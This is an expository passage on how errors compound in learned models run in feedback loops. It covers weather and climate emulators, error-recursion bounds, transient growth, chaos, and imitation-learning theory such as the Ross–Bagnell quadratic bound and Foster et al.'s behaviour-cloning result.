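# Compounding error in learned models that run in feedback loops

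## Learned models that consume their own outputs

A learned model is a function that a training procedure fits to data, rather than one a programmer writes. Many learned models run in feedback loops, where the output of one step directly or indirectly affects the input to the next. Weather models forecast from their own forecasts, language models continue text they have just produced, and a robot's control network receives camera images of a scene that its last command changed. Compounding error is the growth of mistakes in such a loop beyond what the accuracy of the individual steps would suggest. Researchers in weather forecasting, robotics, climate science and language modelling all encountered it and often gave it different names.

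Weather forecasting is a simple example. A network could predict the state of the atmosphere one hour ahead with an error too small for anyone on the ground to notice. To forecast six weeks ahead, it would run about a thousand times, each time using its previous forecast as input. Although the network is very good at forecasting one hour ahead, the longer forecast may become useless well before the six weeks are over.

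*Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a shorter version of this problem. Pangu-Weather is a Huawei forecasting system trained on 39 years of global weather records, with separate networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Its developers made seven-day forecasts with each network alone. Accuracy fell sharply with the one-hour network, which needs 168 runs to cover a week, and far less with the 24-hour network, which needs seven. The one-hour network did worse even though shorter lead times were easier to train. The developers then combined the four networks to keep the number of runs low. A 23-hour forecast, for example, takes three six-hour steps, one three-hour step and two one-hour steps. This shortens the loop but does not explain why accuracy falls over repeated runs.

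Some long loops fail and others stay stable, and an account of compounding error has to explain both outcomes. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight weather models for two simulated years. Four never blew up, while another diverged in every variable within two weeks.

### The basic terms

A *component* is a learned model that forms part of a loop, such as a robot's policy (the function that picks its next action), a model of how a physical system changes, or one block of a larger network. Its *one-step error* is the error of a single prediction made from a correct input. A *rollout* is the sequence that results when each output becomes the next input. Some components take several recent states as input. In *DSO* (2026), a forecasting method for fluid flow, each new prediction replaces the oldest state in the input window, so after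 a few steps the window contains only the network's own output.

*Compounding error* is the amount by which a rollout's error exceeds what the one-step errors would add up to if they had no effect on later inputs. Suppose a weather network adds a hundredth of a degree of warm error at one place each hour. Over a thousand hours, these errors add up to ten degrees. If the forecast is forty degrees too warm, the other thirty are compounding error, which arose because later steps started from wrong inputs. The total can also be less than the sum, when each pass shrinks the errors in its input. Not everyone uses the term this strictly. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measure compounding error as the error at each step of a rollout, and they found that it soon levels off in simple stable systems.

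These models are usually trained without feedback, by *teacher forcing*, in which every training prediction starts from the true history, such as the recorded weather up to noon or the actual first nine words of a sentence. In free running, the model instead trains on its own earlier outputs. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a study of time-series forecasting, explains that free running learns slowly because predictions early in training are poor and their errors accumulate over several steps. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, add a practical reason to prefer teacher forcing, which is that the true history is available for all steps at once, so training needs no rollout. The drawback is that the model never trains on histories containing its own mistakes. Sequence-model researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*.

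Testing can also be offline or online. An *offline test* scores a component on recorded inputs, one prediction at a time. An *online test* runs the component inside its loop. *climt-paraformer* (Wang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for networks that replace a climate model's calculation of rising moist air. Two networks with decent offline scores crashed the simulation after 1,388 and 2,620 ten-minute steps, or about ten and eighteen simulated days.

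Models with similar offline scores can perform very differently once they run inside a simulation. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compute the cloud physics in the climate model ICON. With 200,000 training samples, the network's offline score was 0.67 (where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the recorded outputs), and the simulation lasted five days. With 20 million samples, the score was 0.74 and the simulation lasted at least ten years. The offline score ranked the versions the researchers tried in nearly the right order, but the small difference between 0.67 and 0.74 did not show how much longer the second simulation would last.

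### What the loop feeds back

Loops differ in what returns to the component, and this decides whether anything from outside can correct an error.

In a pure rollout, a model takes its own predictions as input. Learned models of weather and mechanical systems work this way, as do language models when they generate text. A language model produces a token (a word or a piece of one), appends it to the text and runs the same network again on the longer text. A weather rollout receives no new observations after it starts, so nothing can correct the forecast if it drifts from the real weather.

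In control and in coupled simulation, a model's output passes through another system that determines its next input. A robot's policy issues a command, the arm moves, and a camera records its new position. A network inside a climate model computes heating and moistening, and conventional equations use them to calculate the atmospheric state that the network receives next. A language model that acts through software issues a command and receives the result. The robot has an advantage over a pure rollout because the camera image shows when the arm has drifted by two centimetres, but this helps only if the policy has learned what to do when the arm is that far off course. The disadvantage is that the loop's behaviour now depends on parts that nobody trained. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the outside world in such a loop as unknown, only partly observed and beyond the model's control. They also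 point out that the loops nest, since a language-model agent produces every command through a complete token-by-token rollout.

Other models feed their output back in to refine it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure network, passes its predicted structure back through the same network a few times, which is called *recycling*. *Fixed-point iteration* takes the idea further by applying a map repeatedly until it reaches a *fixed point*, a value that the map returns unchanged. In both procedures, each iteration is another attempt at the same answer, and no simulated time passes between iterations. AlphaFold can use the protein's sequence on every pass.

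In all these loops, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while the loop runs. Retraining models on data that earlier models generated is a separate, slower loop that changes the weights.

### What counts as success

A five-day weather forecast succeeds if it matches how the weather actually develops over those days. A storm predicted for Thursday has to occur on Thursday, and forecasters can measure the error at every step by comparing the forecast with the recorded weather. A learned model that a robot uses to plan its next movements must also match what actually happens at each step, but over a shorter period.

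The atmosphere magnifies small disturbances, so even a perfect model that started from slightly wrong measurements would stop matching the day-to-day weather within weeks. A six-month run should therefore be judged by whether it stays in a realistic regime, with cold winters and storms of plausible strength. A network inside a climate model has to meet the same standard. Roughly the same standard applies to the policy of a walking robot, which need not place its feet where the demonstrator did as long as it keeps walking.

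Realism has to be measured in more than one way, because a model can pass one check and fail another. Lehmann and colleagues checked for values that grow without bound, loss of the seasons and excess fine-scale detail. Pangu-Weather's values never grew without bound, but it settled into a state without seasons. Tracking and realism can also conflict. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) notes that training a model to reduce its errors over longer forecasts typically makes its maps blurrier. A blurred storm lowers the average error because it is never very wrong anywhere, but it does not look like a real storm.

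When a model refines a draft over several passes, only the final output has to be right, so early passes can be badly wrong without harm. *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy* followed predictions for 426 complexes, each an antibody bound to its target, through three rounds of recycling, in which the model's output is fed back in as input. About half of the predictions that had reached at least medium accuracy after the third round were incorrect before recycling began, so feeding outputs back removed errors in these cases. However, the iteration can also settle firmly on a wrong structure, so checking whether the output still changes does not show whether it is correct.

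### Two causes of failure

One cause is that the loop magnifies small differences. If the same loop runs twice from slightly different starting points, the two runs will either converge or separate. The *gain* is the factor by which one pass multiplies a small difference. After a hundred passes, a gain of 1.05 makes the difference more than a hundred times larger, while a gain of 0.95 leaves less than one per cent of it. A one-step error is a small difference between the true state and the predicted one, so each later pass multiplies it by the gain too. Even a faithful model of an unstable system has to magnify differences, so the learned component isn't necessarily at fault. Lambert and colleagues found that the dynamics of the system being predicted affected the error more than any other factor they varied. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained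 networks to imitate an expert controller for a simulated two-legged walker. The error on single actions hardly changed from one training update to the next, but the reward over runs of 1,000 steps fluctuated widely.

The other cause is *distribution shift*: the loop produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Recordings of human driving contain few pictures of a car halfway onto the verge, because human drivers seldom go there. A policy trained on those recordings may drift slightly towards the verge, receive pictures unlike any in the recordings, steer worse, and drift further. Its one-step error is still correct for the recordings, but it doesn't measure how well the policy steers in this new situation. The cloud network of Sarauer and colleagues was trained on twelve January days of a simulation with a five-kilometre grid, then used in every season in a model with an 80-kilometre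 grid. Control engineers know an older form of the problem, which Amo Alonso and Pavone connect to exposure bias. A model fitted to data collected without feedback can be arbitrarily poor in the conditions where a controller needs it, even when its prediction error on that data is small.

The two causes can be separated in principle. Under magnification alone, the loop enlarges earlier errors, while each new error stays as small as the offline test indicated. Under distribution shift, the new errors get larger. In a failing loop the two usually reinforce each other, because a magnified error moves the system towards inputs less like its training data, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which came first. It still matters which one dominates, because broader training data can shrink the new errors but cannot stop an unstable system from enlarging whatever errors remain.

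## How a small error grows or shrinks with each pass

How far a rollout drifts depends mainly on the size of each new one-step error and on the gain. A short derivation combines the two into an upper bound on the total error.

### The error recursion

The true state at step t is x(t), and the true system F gives the next state, x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The learned model f starts from the correct state and then runs on its own outputs, producing the predicted states y(t). The rollout error e(t) is the distance between y(t) and x(t).

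The next error is the distance between f(y(t)) and F(x(t)). To split it into two parts, add and subtract f(x(t)), the prediction the model would have made from the correct state:

f(y(t)) − F(x(t)) = [f(y(t)) − f(x(t))] + [f(x(t)) − F(x(t))]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the model a wrong input. Its size is at most L·e(t), where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, or worst-case gain. The second bracket is the one-step error. If that never exceeds ε, then

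e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

From a correct start, the limit is ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) after H steps. When L is not 1, this sum equals

ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

and when L is exactly 1 it is Hε. A rollout that starts from a slightly wrong state has a further term, L^H·e(0), which *SJEPA* (2026), a method that combines formulas with neural networks to predict how a system changes, includes in its version of the bound.

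With a one-step error of 0.01, the limits are:

| Gain L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,378 |

If each pass adds an error of 0.01 and the gain is 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the loop runs. Lambert and colleagues saw errors level off this way in their stable systems. A contraction that runs repeatedly on the same problem also settles at a single fixed point. With a gain of 1, the errors add up, reaching 1 after 100 passes. With a gain of 1.1, the total after 100 passes is about 1,378, of which 1 is the sum of the one-step errors and the other 1,377 comes from compounding.

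When the gain is above 1, the earliest errors contribute most to the total because the loop multiplies them most often. At a gain of 1.1, errors from the first ten steps account for about 61% of the error limit at step 100. Halving the one-step error ε doubles the number of steps a loop with gain 1 can run before it reaches a given error, but adds only about seven steps at a gain of 1.1.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) works out this analysis for learned models that an agent uses to plan its actions. It also covers systems with random outcomes, where the error is a distance between two probability distributions. The paper shows that no tighter bound holds in general. If the true system maps x to Kx and the model maps x to Kx + ε, with K positive, the model makes the same error in the same direction at every step, so the rollout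 error equals the full sum in the bound.

The theorem by Asadi and colleagues uses the smaller of the model's gain and the true system's gain. The version with the true system's gain comes from adding and subtracting F(y(t)) instead of f(x(t)), so its one-step error is the error at y(t), a state the model produced. They could use both versions because they assumed that the one-step error stays below ε at every state. An offline test checks only recorded states, so it supports only the version with the model's gain. *ATLAS* (2026), a planning method, uses that version. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the true system's gain, so its proof requires the error limit to hold on the model's own predictions.

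### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

An offline test measures the one-step error ε but not the gain L. The error ε limits how far the model's outputs can be from the right values. L depends on the function's slope, or how fast the output changes with the input, and two functions can have close values but quite different slopes.

Suppose the true system multiplies its state x by 0.99 at each step, and the learned model multiplies it by 1.01. When tested on inputs from 0 to 1, the model has a one-step error of at most 0.02. After 500 steps from x = 1, the true value has shrunk to 0.0066 and the model's value has grown to 145. The model leaves the tested range in this run, but a large error can also build up inside the range. Starting from x = 0.01, the model stays inside it for 462 steps, and its one-step error never exceeds 0.02. By then its value is almost 1, while the true value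 is about 0.0001.

A ripple of 0.001·sin(1000x) changes a model's output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) bounds the gain in the recursion by the true system's gain plus the Lipschitz constant of the model's error as a function of the input. This bound is 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 in the first example and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 when the ripple is added to a true slope of 0.9.

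A rollout can stay accurate even when the model's slope is steep. In the ripple example, the one-step error stays below 0.001 everywhere, so the bound that uses the true system's gain limits the rollout error to 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01. For the model 1.01x, the same calculation gives 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which is too loose to be useful because it is larger than any input in the test.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, found the same problem in networks trained on the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection whose path never settles or repeats. One network learned the system's rates of change with an average error below 5%, but visited the wrong states in a long run. They then trained a network of the same design to match the slopes as well as the values. The error in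 the long-run average state fell from 15.2 to 0.65, although the two networks were about equally accurate on values. The network trained on values alone had learned roughly the right rate at which small differences grow, but was badly wrong about the rate at which stray states return to the system's usual ones.

This remedy needs the true slopes, which a recording does not contain. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) instead uses states that lie close together in the data. On noisy recordings, its method recovered rates of growth and decay more accurately than ordinary training did.

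### Gains multiply round a loop

When a loop contains several components, as many do, no single component's gain determines whether errors grow. If one component multiplies a difference by at most 0.8 and the next by at most 1.3, one circuit multiplies it by at most 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and 100 circuits multiply it by at most about 50. Someone who tested only the first component would see errors shrink and might conclude that the loop was safe. A loop can also be stable even if one component amplifies errors. If the first component's maximum gain were 0.75 instead of 0.8, each circuit would multiply the difference by at most 0.975, and errors would die out.

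The effect of an error also depends on where in the chain it occurs. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the error after two consecutive steps is at most the second step's own error plus the first step's error times the second step's gain. If both components here make errors of 0.01 and the second has a gain of 1.3, the total after one pass through the loop is at most 0.01 + 1.3 × 0.01 = 0.023. Reducing the first component's error therefore lowers this limit more than an equal reduction in the second's, at least when the second component's output is what counts.

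The product of the worst-case gains is an upper limit on the circuit's gain. The actual gain is lower when one component amplifies errors in a direction that the other suppresses.

### Errors that grow first and decay later

A state usually consists of many numbers, and a pass can enlarge an error in one of them while it shrinks the errors in others. Errors therefore do not necessarily grow forever when the worst-case gain is above 1.

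Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, gives the example of a matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). On each pass, the new error in the first number is 0.9 times its old error plus 5 times the old error in the second number, while the error in the second number shrinks by a tenth. If the second number starts with an error of 1 and the first with none, the errors in the first and second numbers are 5 and 0.9 after one pass, and 9 and 0.81 after two. The error in the first number peaks at about 19.4 on the ninth and tenth passes. It then declines as the second number's error adds less on each pass, and it is below 1 by pass 55.

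This matrix has a worst-case gain of about 5.2, which is the most an error can be multiplied by in one pass, and a spectral radius of 0.9, which describes the rate at which errors change in the long run. When the spectral radius is below 1 and the worst-case gain is above 1, errors can grow temporarily before they shrink. This is called *transient growth*.

The temporary increase has a lasting effect if the loop keeps making new errors. If every pass adds a new error of 0.01 to the second number, the error in the first number eventually levels off at 5. That is fifty times larger than in a contraction with gain 0.9, where the same new errors level off at 0.1, even though both loops are stable.

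Buehlmaier measured the spectral radius and worst-case gain in looped transformers, which are language models that apply one block of layers repeatedly. In one group of small networks with random weights, nine out of ten settled to a fixed point. At those fixed points, the spectral radius averaged 0.84 and the worst-case gain averaged 1.88. A test that required every pass to be a contraction would have rejected all the networks that settled.

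A spectral radius below 1 on every pass doesn't guarantee that errors shrink in a nonlinear model, because the model's slopes change with the state and each pass therefore has a different matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) both have a spectral radius of 0.5. Repeating either one alone would eventually shrink every error, but alternating them multiplies an error by about 4.5 every two passes. If the worst-case gain is below 1 on every pass, errors can't grow, whatever order the matrices come in.

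Pervez and Locatello (2026) argue in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* that transient error growth drives much of the drift in learned simulators. They tested this on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes solitary waves and is not chaotic, so they could attribute any long-run divergence to the model. During training, they penalised slopes that cause transient growth or that line up badly from one step to the next. The penalty made a standard network slightly less accurate over very short forecasts but more accurate over long ones.

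### Chaos and the limit on tracking

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that nearby states separate exponentially on average but stay within bounds. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate of this separation, and the *Lyapunov time* is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

If a perfect model starts with an error of a thousandth of the system's normal range, the error reaches the full range after about seven Lyapunov times. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely delays this by only 2.3 Lyapunov times. A learned model also makes new errors at each step, so its predictions usually diverge from the true path sooner.

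Forcing the model's gain below 1 does not solve this either, because a model with gain 0.9 would shrink differences that the real system enlarges. If the real system multiplies x by 1.1 and the model multiplies it by 0.9, the model's error at x = 1 is already 0.2 after one step. Asadi and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained models of a balancing pole and a swinging pendulum with various caps on the network's weights, which also cap its gain. The best controllers were those trained on models with an intermediate cap.

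A model can lose the true path of a chaotic system and still reproduce its long-run statistics. Two runs of the Lorenz system from slightly different states soon diverge, yet over a long time they visit the same states equally often. *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* (2026) tested whether learned models keep this property. On the Lorenz system, the models' average Lyapunov exponents were within 0.023 of the true value of 0.907. The results were much worse on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a common test case in which a chaotic pattern varies along a line. Most versions of the model tracked the true path for about two Lyapunov times, and all 195 long rollouts failed before reaching 200 Lyapunov times.

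A mathematical result called shadowing, which Park and colleagues draw on, helps explain why the statistics can stay accurate. In an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model is close to the truth in both values and slopes, then for every true path the model has a path that starts slightly differently and stays near it forever. This path may be unusual for the model, however, so its existence alone does not guarantee correct averages.

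When a model's rollout of a chaotic system diverges, a plot of the error doesn't show whether the growth comes from the system or the model. In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) separated the two sources. They recorded a model's one-step errors and calculated how large those errors would have grown under the true equations. They then divided the model's actual rollout error by this figure. A ratio near 1 means the model's errors grow about as much as they would in the true system, and a high ratio means the model adds further growth.

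On a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, two small networks had rollout errors of 0.07 and 0.84 after one Lyapunov time. The true equations would have turned their one-step errors into 0.07 and 0.13, so nearly all the excess error of the worse network came from its slopes. Another model had a one-step error of 0.4% but lost its forecasting skill within four steps, in a system with a Lyapunov time of 57 steps. Over four steps, chaos would enlarge an error by about 7% on average, too little to explain that failure.

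The ratio also indicated when training on slopes would help. This training cut the error by more than 10% in all 20 runs where the ratio had been at least 4, but in only 1 of the 34 where it had been 1.25 or less. Bangera and Gupta chose these cut-offs after seeing the results, though nearby values gave a similar split. In the smaller models with low ratios, the extra training made the rollouts worse because it reduced one-step accuracy and there was no excess growth to remove.

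### Why the bound is often far too high

The recursion gives an upper limit on the error, and real rollouts often stay far below it because few loops meet all of its worst-case assumptions. For some robot-imitation problems, though, exponential growth is provably unavoidable.

The worst-case bound assumes that the error always points in the direction the model amplifies most. In the matrix example above, ten passes at the worst-case gain would multiply an error by about 13 million, but the actual growth peaks at a factor of about 19. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, studied the role of direction in 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Some of the networks predicted a rate of change, which a numerical method used to take a small step. These networks had a gain close to 1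 in every direction, and their error grew in proportion to the number of steps, as the recursion gives for L = 1. Networks that predicted the next state directly had eigenvalues well above 1, and their error growth depended on the error's direction. In some models, a training penalty on error growth slowed that growth without lowering the largest eigenvalue.

The formula also uses the largest gain, L, at every step. Suppose a loop has a gain of 2 in one small region, which it visits on one pass in ten, and a gain of 0.8 elsewhere. Over ten passes, an error shrinks to about 27% of its original size, but the formula, with L = 2, allows growth of up to about a thousandfold.

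One-step errors can also cancel. At a gain of 1, a hundred errors of 0.01 with the same sign add up to 1. If their signs are random, the typical total is about 0.1.

Finally, errors saturate. If a quantity always stays between −1 and 1, no prediction within that range can be wrong by more than 2. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the upper bound on the error passes 2 after 32 steps and is no longer useful, although it keeps rising and reaches 1,378 by step 100.

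Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how differences between states grow in a network that predicts videos of drifting handwritten digits. The spectral radius of a single step averaged 1.29, and twenty steps at that rate would multiply a difference by about 163. When they ran pairs of states through twenty steps, the difference grew by a factor of no more than 1.29 in total in 95% of pairs. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the calculation overestimates growth, because they picked the pairs at random. Such states may start far apart and have less room to separate than two nearly identical ones.

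The bound can also be too low if ε or L is estimated from recorded states and the rollout moves outside their range. In the example with 0.99x and 1.01x, the one-step error was at most 0.02 in the offline test, which used inputs up to 1. When the model's value reaches 145, the one-step error is about 2.9.

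## How a loop carries a model away from its training data

When a component runs in a loop, its early mistakes can lead to inputs unlike the recordings. This is called *self-induced distribution shift*. No offline test has measured the component's error on these inputs, and it can be much larger than on the recordings.

### A driver that never saw a mistake

Designers of learned driving systems met the problem early. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. His paper *ALVINN* reports that he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of the road at many positions and angles. The correct output for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the training data included many recoveries. He hoped to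 train later versions on a human driver instead, but warned that the network would need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a new version of his driving network, which learned in about five minutes from a person driving a van at four miles per hour. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the view from a van that had drifted to one side. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift and rotate each image, making 14 more that showed the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side or up to six degrees off course. For each new image, he calculated the steering that would take the van back to the point the driver was heading for. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top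 speed.

Inputs can also become unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the loop. On one dirt road, ALVINN learned to steer mainly by the ditch on the right. When it drove the same road in the other direction, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. In that case, the change of direction made the images unfamiliar. But a network trained only on centred views can meet unfamiliar images on the same road, in the same direction and weather, because it steered slightly wrong a moment earlier.

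A model with a good offline score can still drift away from its training data. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learned driver for a video game that computed its steering angle from the screen image with a linear formula. It failed three or four times per lap, and overfitting was not the explanation, because its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. Training on more recordings of the same kind did not fix the problem. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had a similar problem with far more data. The Register (2018) reported that Waymo's experimental network, trained on the equivalent of 30 million examples, responded properly to stop signs and traffic lights but drove badly when testers pushed it off its path or put it close to a collision.

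### How much one mistake can cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much compounding errors can add to a policy's cost. Suppose a policy makes T decisions in a row, and each step costs between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a step spent off the road and 0 for a step on it. On the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make εT of them on average. When mistakes can affect later steps, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

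To derive it, imagine that the expert and the policy start from the same state and have the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they visit the same states. The chance that the policy makes its first mistake at step t is therefore at most ε(t), its error rate on the expert's states at that step. The offline test gives no information about what the policy does next. In the worst case it pays the full cost at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possible times of the first mistake gives

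extra cost ≤ ε(1)·T + ε(2)·(T − 1) + … + ε(T)·1

Each error rate is multiplied by at most T, and the error rates add up to εT, so the total is at most εT². If the error rate is the same at every step, the total is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half that bound.

A robot walking along a cliff edge comes close to the worst case, because it can't undo a fall. If ε is 0.001, the robot has fallen by step t with probability 1 − 0.999^t. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives an average of 4.9 lost steps, compared with 0.1 if the robot lost only the step on which each mistake happened. About 9.5% of runs contain a fall, and those runs lose about 51 steps on average.

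| Steps T | Loss if mistakes had no later effect (εT) | Average steps lost at the cliff | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows in longer runs because the loss can't exceed the total number of steps.

Errors can grow quadratically even without a cliff. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) gives an example that amounts to tracking whether the number of 1s in a stream of digits is odd or even. The learner works out each answer from the new digit and its own previous answer, so after one mistake all its answers are wrong until another mistake corrects them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number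 of wrong answers in a problem of this kind. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, it gives 4.7.

The training data in this example contain every combination of digit and previous answer, so the learner never receives an unfamiliar input. The quadratic bound covers every way an early mistake can spoil later steps, and distribution shift is only one of them.

### When mistakes can be undone

Mistakes are easier to recover from in most tasks than at a cliff edge. The quantity u measures a task's *recoverability*. It is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. At the cliff edge, u can be as large as T. On a wide, empty road where the expert needs at most three steps to get back into lane, u is at most 3.

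Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε′, where ε′ is the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Their proof compares a sequence of runs. The expert drives the whole first run. In the second, the policy takes the first step and the expert does the rest. In the third, the policy takes the first two steps, and so on until the policy drives alone. Each change from one run to the next replaces one expert action with a policy action and leaves the expert in charge afterwards, so it adds at most u, and only if the two actions differ. There are T changes, and the actions differ with average probability ε′. With u = 3, T = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, the policy loses at most 0.3 steps.

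The catch is that an offline test measures ε, not ε′. Suppose that one correct action always brings the car back on course at no further cost, so that u is 1. Five policies all have an error rate of 0.1% on course, and they differ only in how often they choose the wrong action when they are off course:

| Error rate off course | Average mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
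| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 4.9 |

All five have the same offline score. The policy in the last row never recovers and does as badly as the robot on the cliff, although an expert could correct its mistake in one step. The policy that errs 90% of the time when off course makes 0.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 1.9 in 200, so its total grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run. Linear growth is possible when mistakes can be corrected, but the policy must also have learned to correct them. The training method DAgger teaches this by having the expert label states that the policy has reached.

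Bagnell suggests reading T in the quadratic bound as how long one mistake can have consequences, rather than as the total number of decisions. A driver who makes 10,000 steering decisions but can correct any error within 20 of them has an effective T closer to 20.

### Why longer tasks need not be harder to imitate

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound does not establish that learning from recordings alone is fundamentally worse on long tasks, though researchers had often read it that way. The paper studied policies trained with the *log-loss* to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, a method called *behaviour cloning*. For every recorded step, this loss adds log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Language models usually train on the same loss.

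For an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state, they proved that the trained policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R·log(2N/δ)/n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, R is the range of the total reward over a run, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the run, T, does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T but not to T².

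The proof replaces the error rate per step with the probability that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the policy's own therefore adds no further loss. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, and training on n complete demonstrations reduces the probability of such a run to roughly log(N)/n, regardless of their length.

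Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct. The pessimistic conclusion came from combining it with a separate worst-case estimate of ε, and the two worst cases don't occur together. After training on n demonstrations, ε can be as high as log(N)/n only if the mistakes bunch together in a few runs. But a loss near εT² requires mistakes to be spread so thinly that hardly any run contains more than one. In that case, ε is smaller by a factor of about T, which cancels one of the bound's two factors of T.

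The result depends on several assumptions. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical policies do. If each step has its own parameters, a longer task requires more learning, and the quadratic growth can return. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward. In the proof, any difference between two actions counts as a disagreement, which suits choices such as left or right. Foster and colleagues say the mathematics extends beyond discrete actions, but a learned steering angle will rarely match the expert's exactly, and continuous actions bring other difficulties.

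The most disputed assumption is that one of the candidate policies copies the expert perfectly. Bagnell had called this kind of assumption "generally far too strict". Foster and colleagues acknowledge that if even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps, choosing the policy with the fewest mismatched actions can again lose about εT². For log-loss, they keep a guarantee that does not depend on the length of the run, but only if some candidate comes close to the expert over whole runs, which is a stronger condition than a low error rate per step. Bagnell's video-game driver may have failed because no candidate matched the expert. A linear formula is unlikely to copy a person's steering exactly, which would explain why extra recordings did not help.

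Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on runs of different lengths, rescaling the rewards so that the expert's average score was the same at every length. For a simulated two-legged walker, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, it got slightly smaller. The shortfall grew with length when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the task, because longer sequences need a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. The experiments were favourable to the theory in one respect, because the imitator always had the same architecture as the expert. A perfect copy was therefore possible, which is not guaranteed when a network learns from people.

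Under the theorem's assumptions, querying the expert during training can't improve the guarantee in general. Foster and colleagues still expect this to help in practice. They think that instability in imitation learning is real, but that the standard theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

### Telling shift from amplification

Amplification, where the loop's gain enlarges earlier errors, can occur without any distribution shift. For example, suppose a dial's pointer position, measured as a fraction of a full turn, doubles at every step. A model learns this rule from recordings that cover the whole dial evenly, but each one-step prediction is a thousandth of a turn too far, wherever the pointer is. Every position the model can produce is in its training data. But when the model runs on its own predictions, each step doubles the existing error and adds another thousandth of a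 turn, so after eight steps the prediction is off by about a quarter of a turn.

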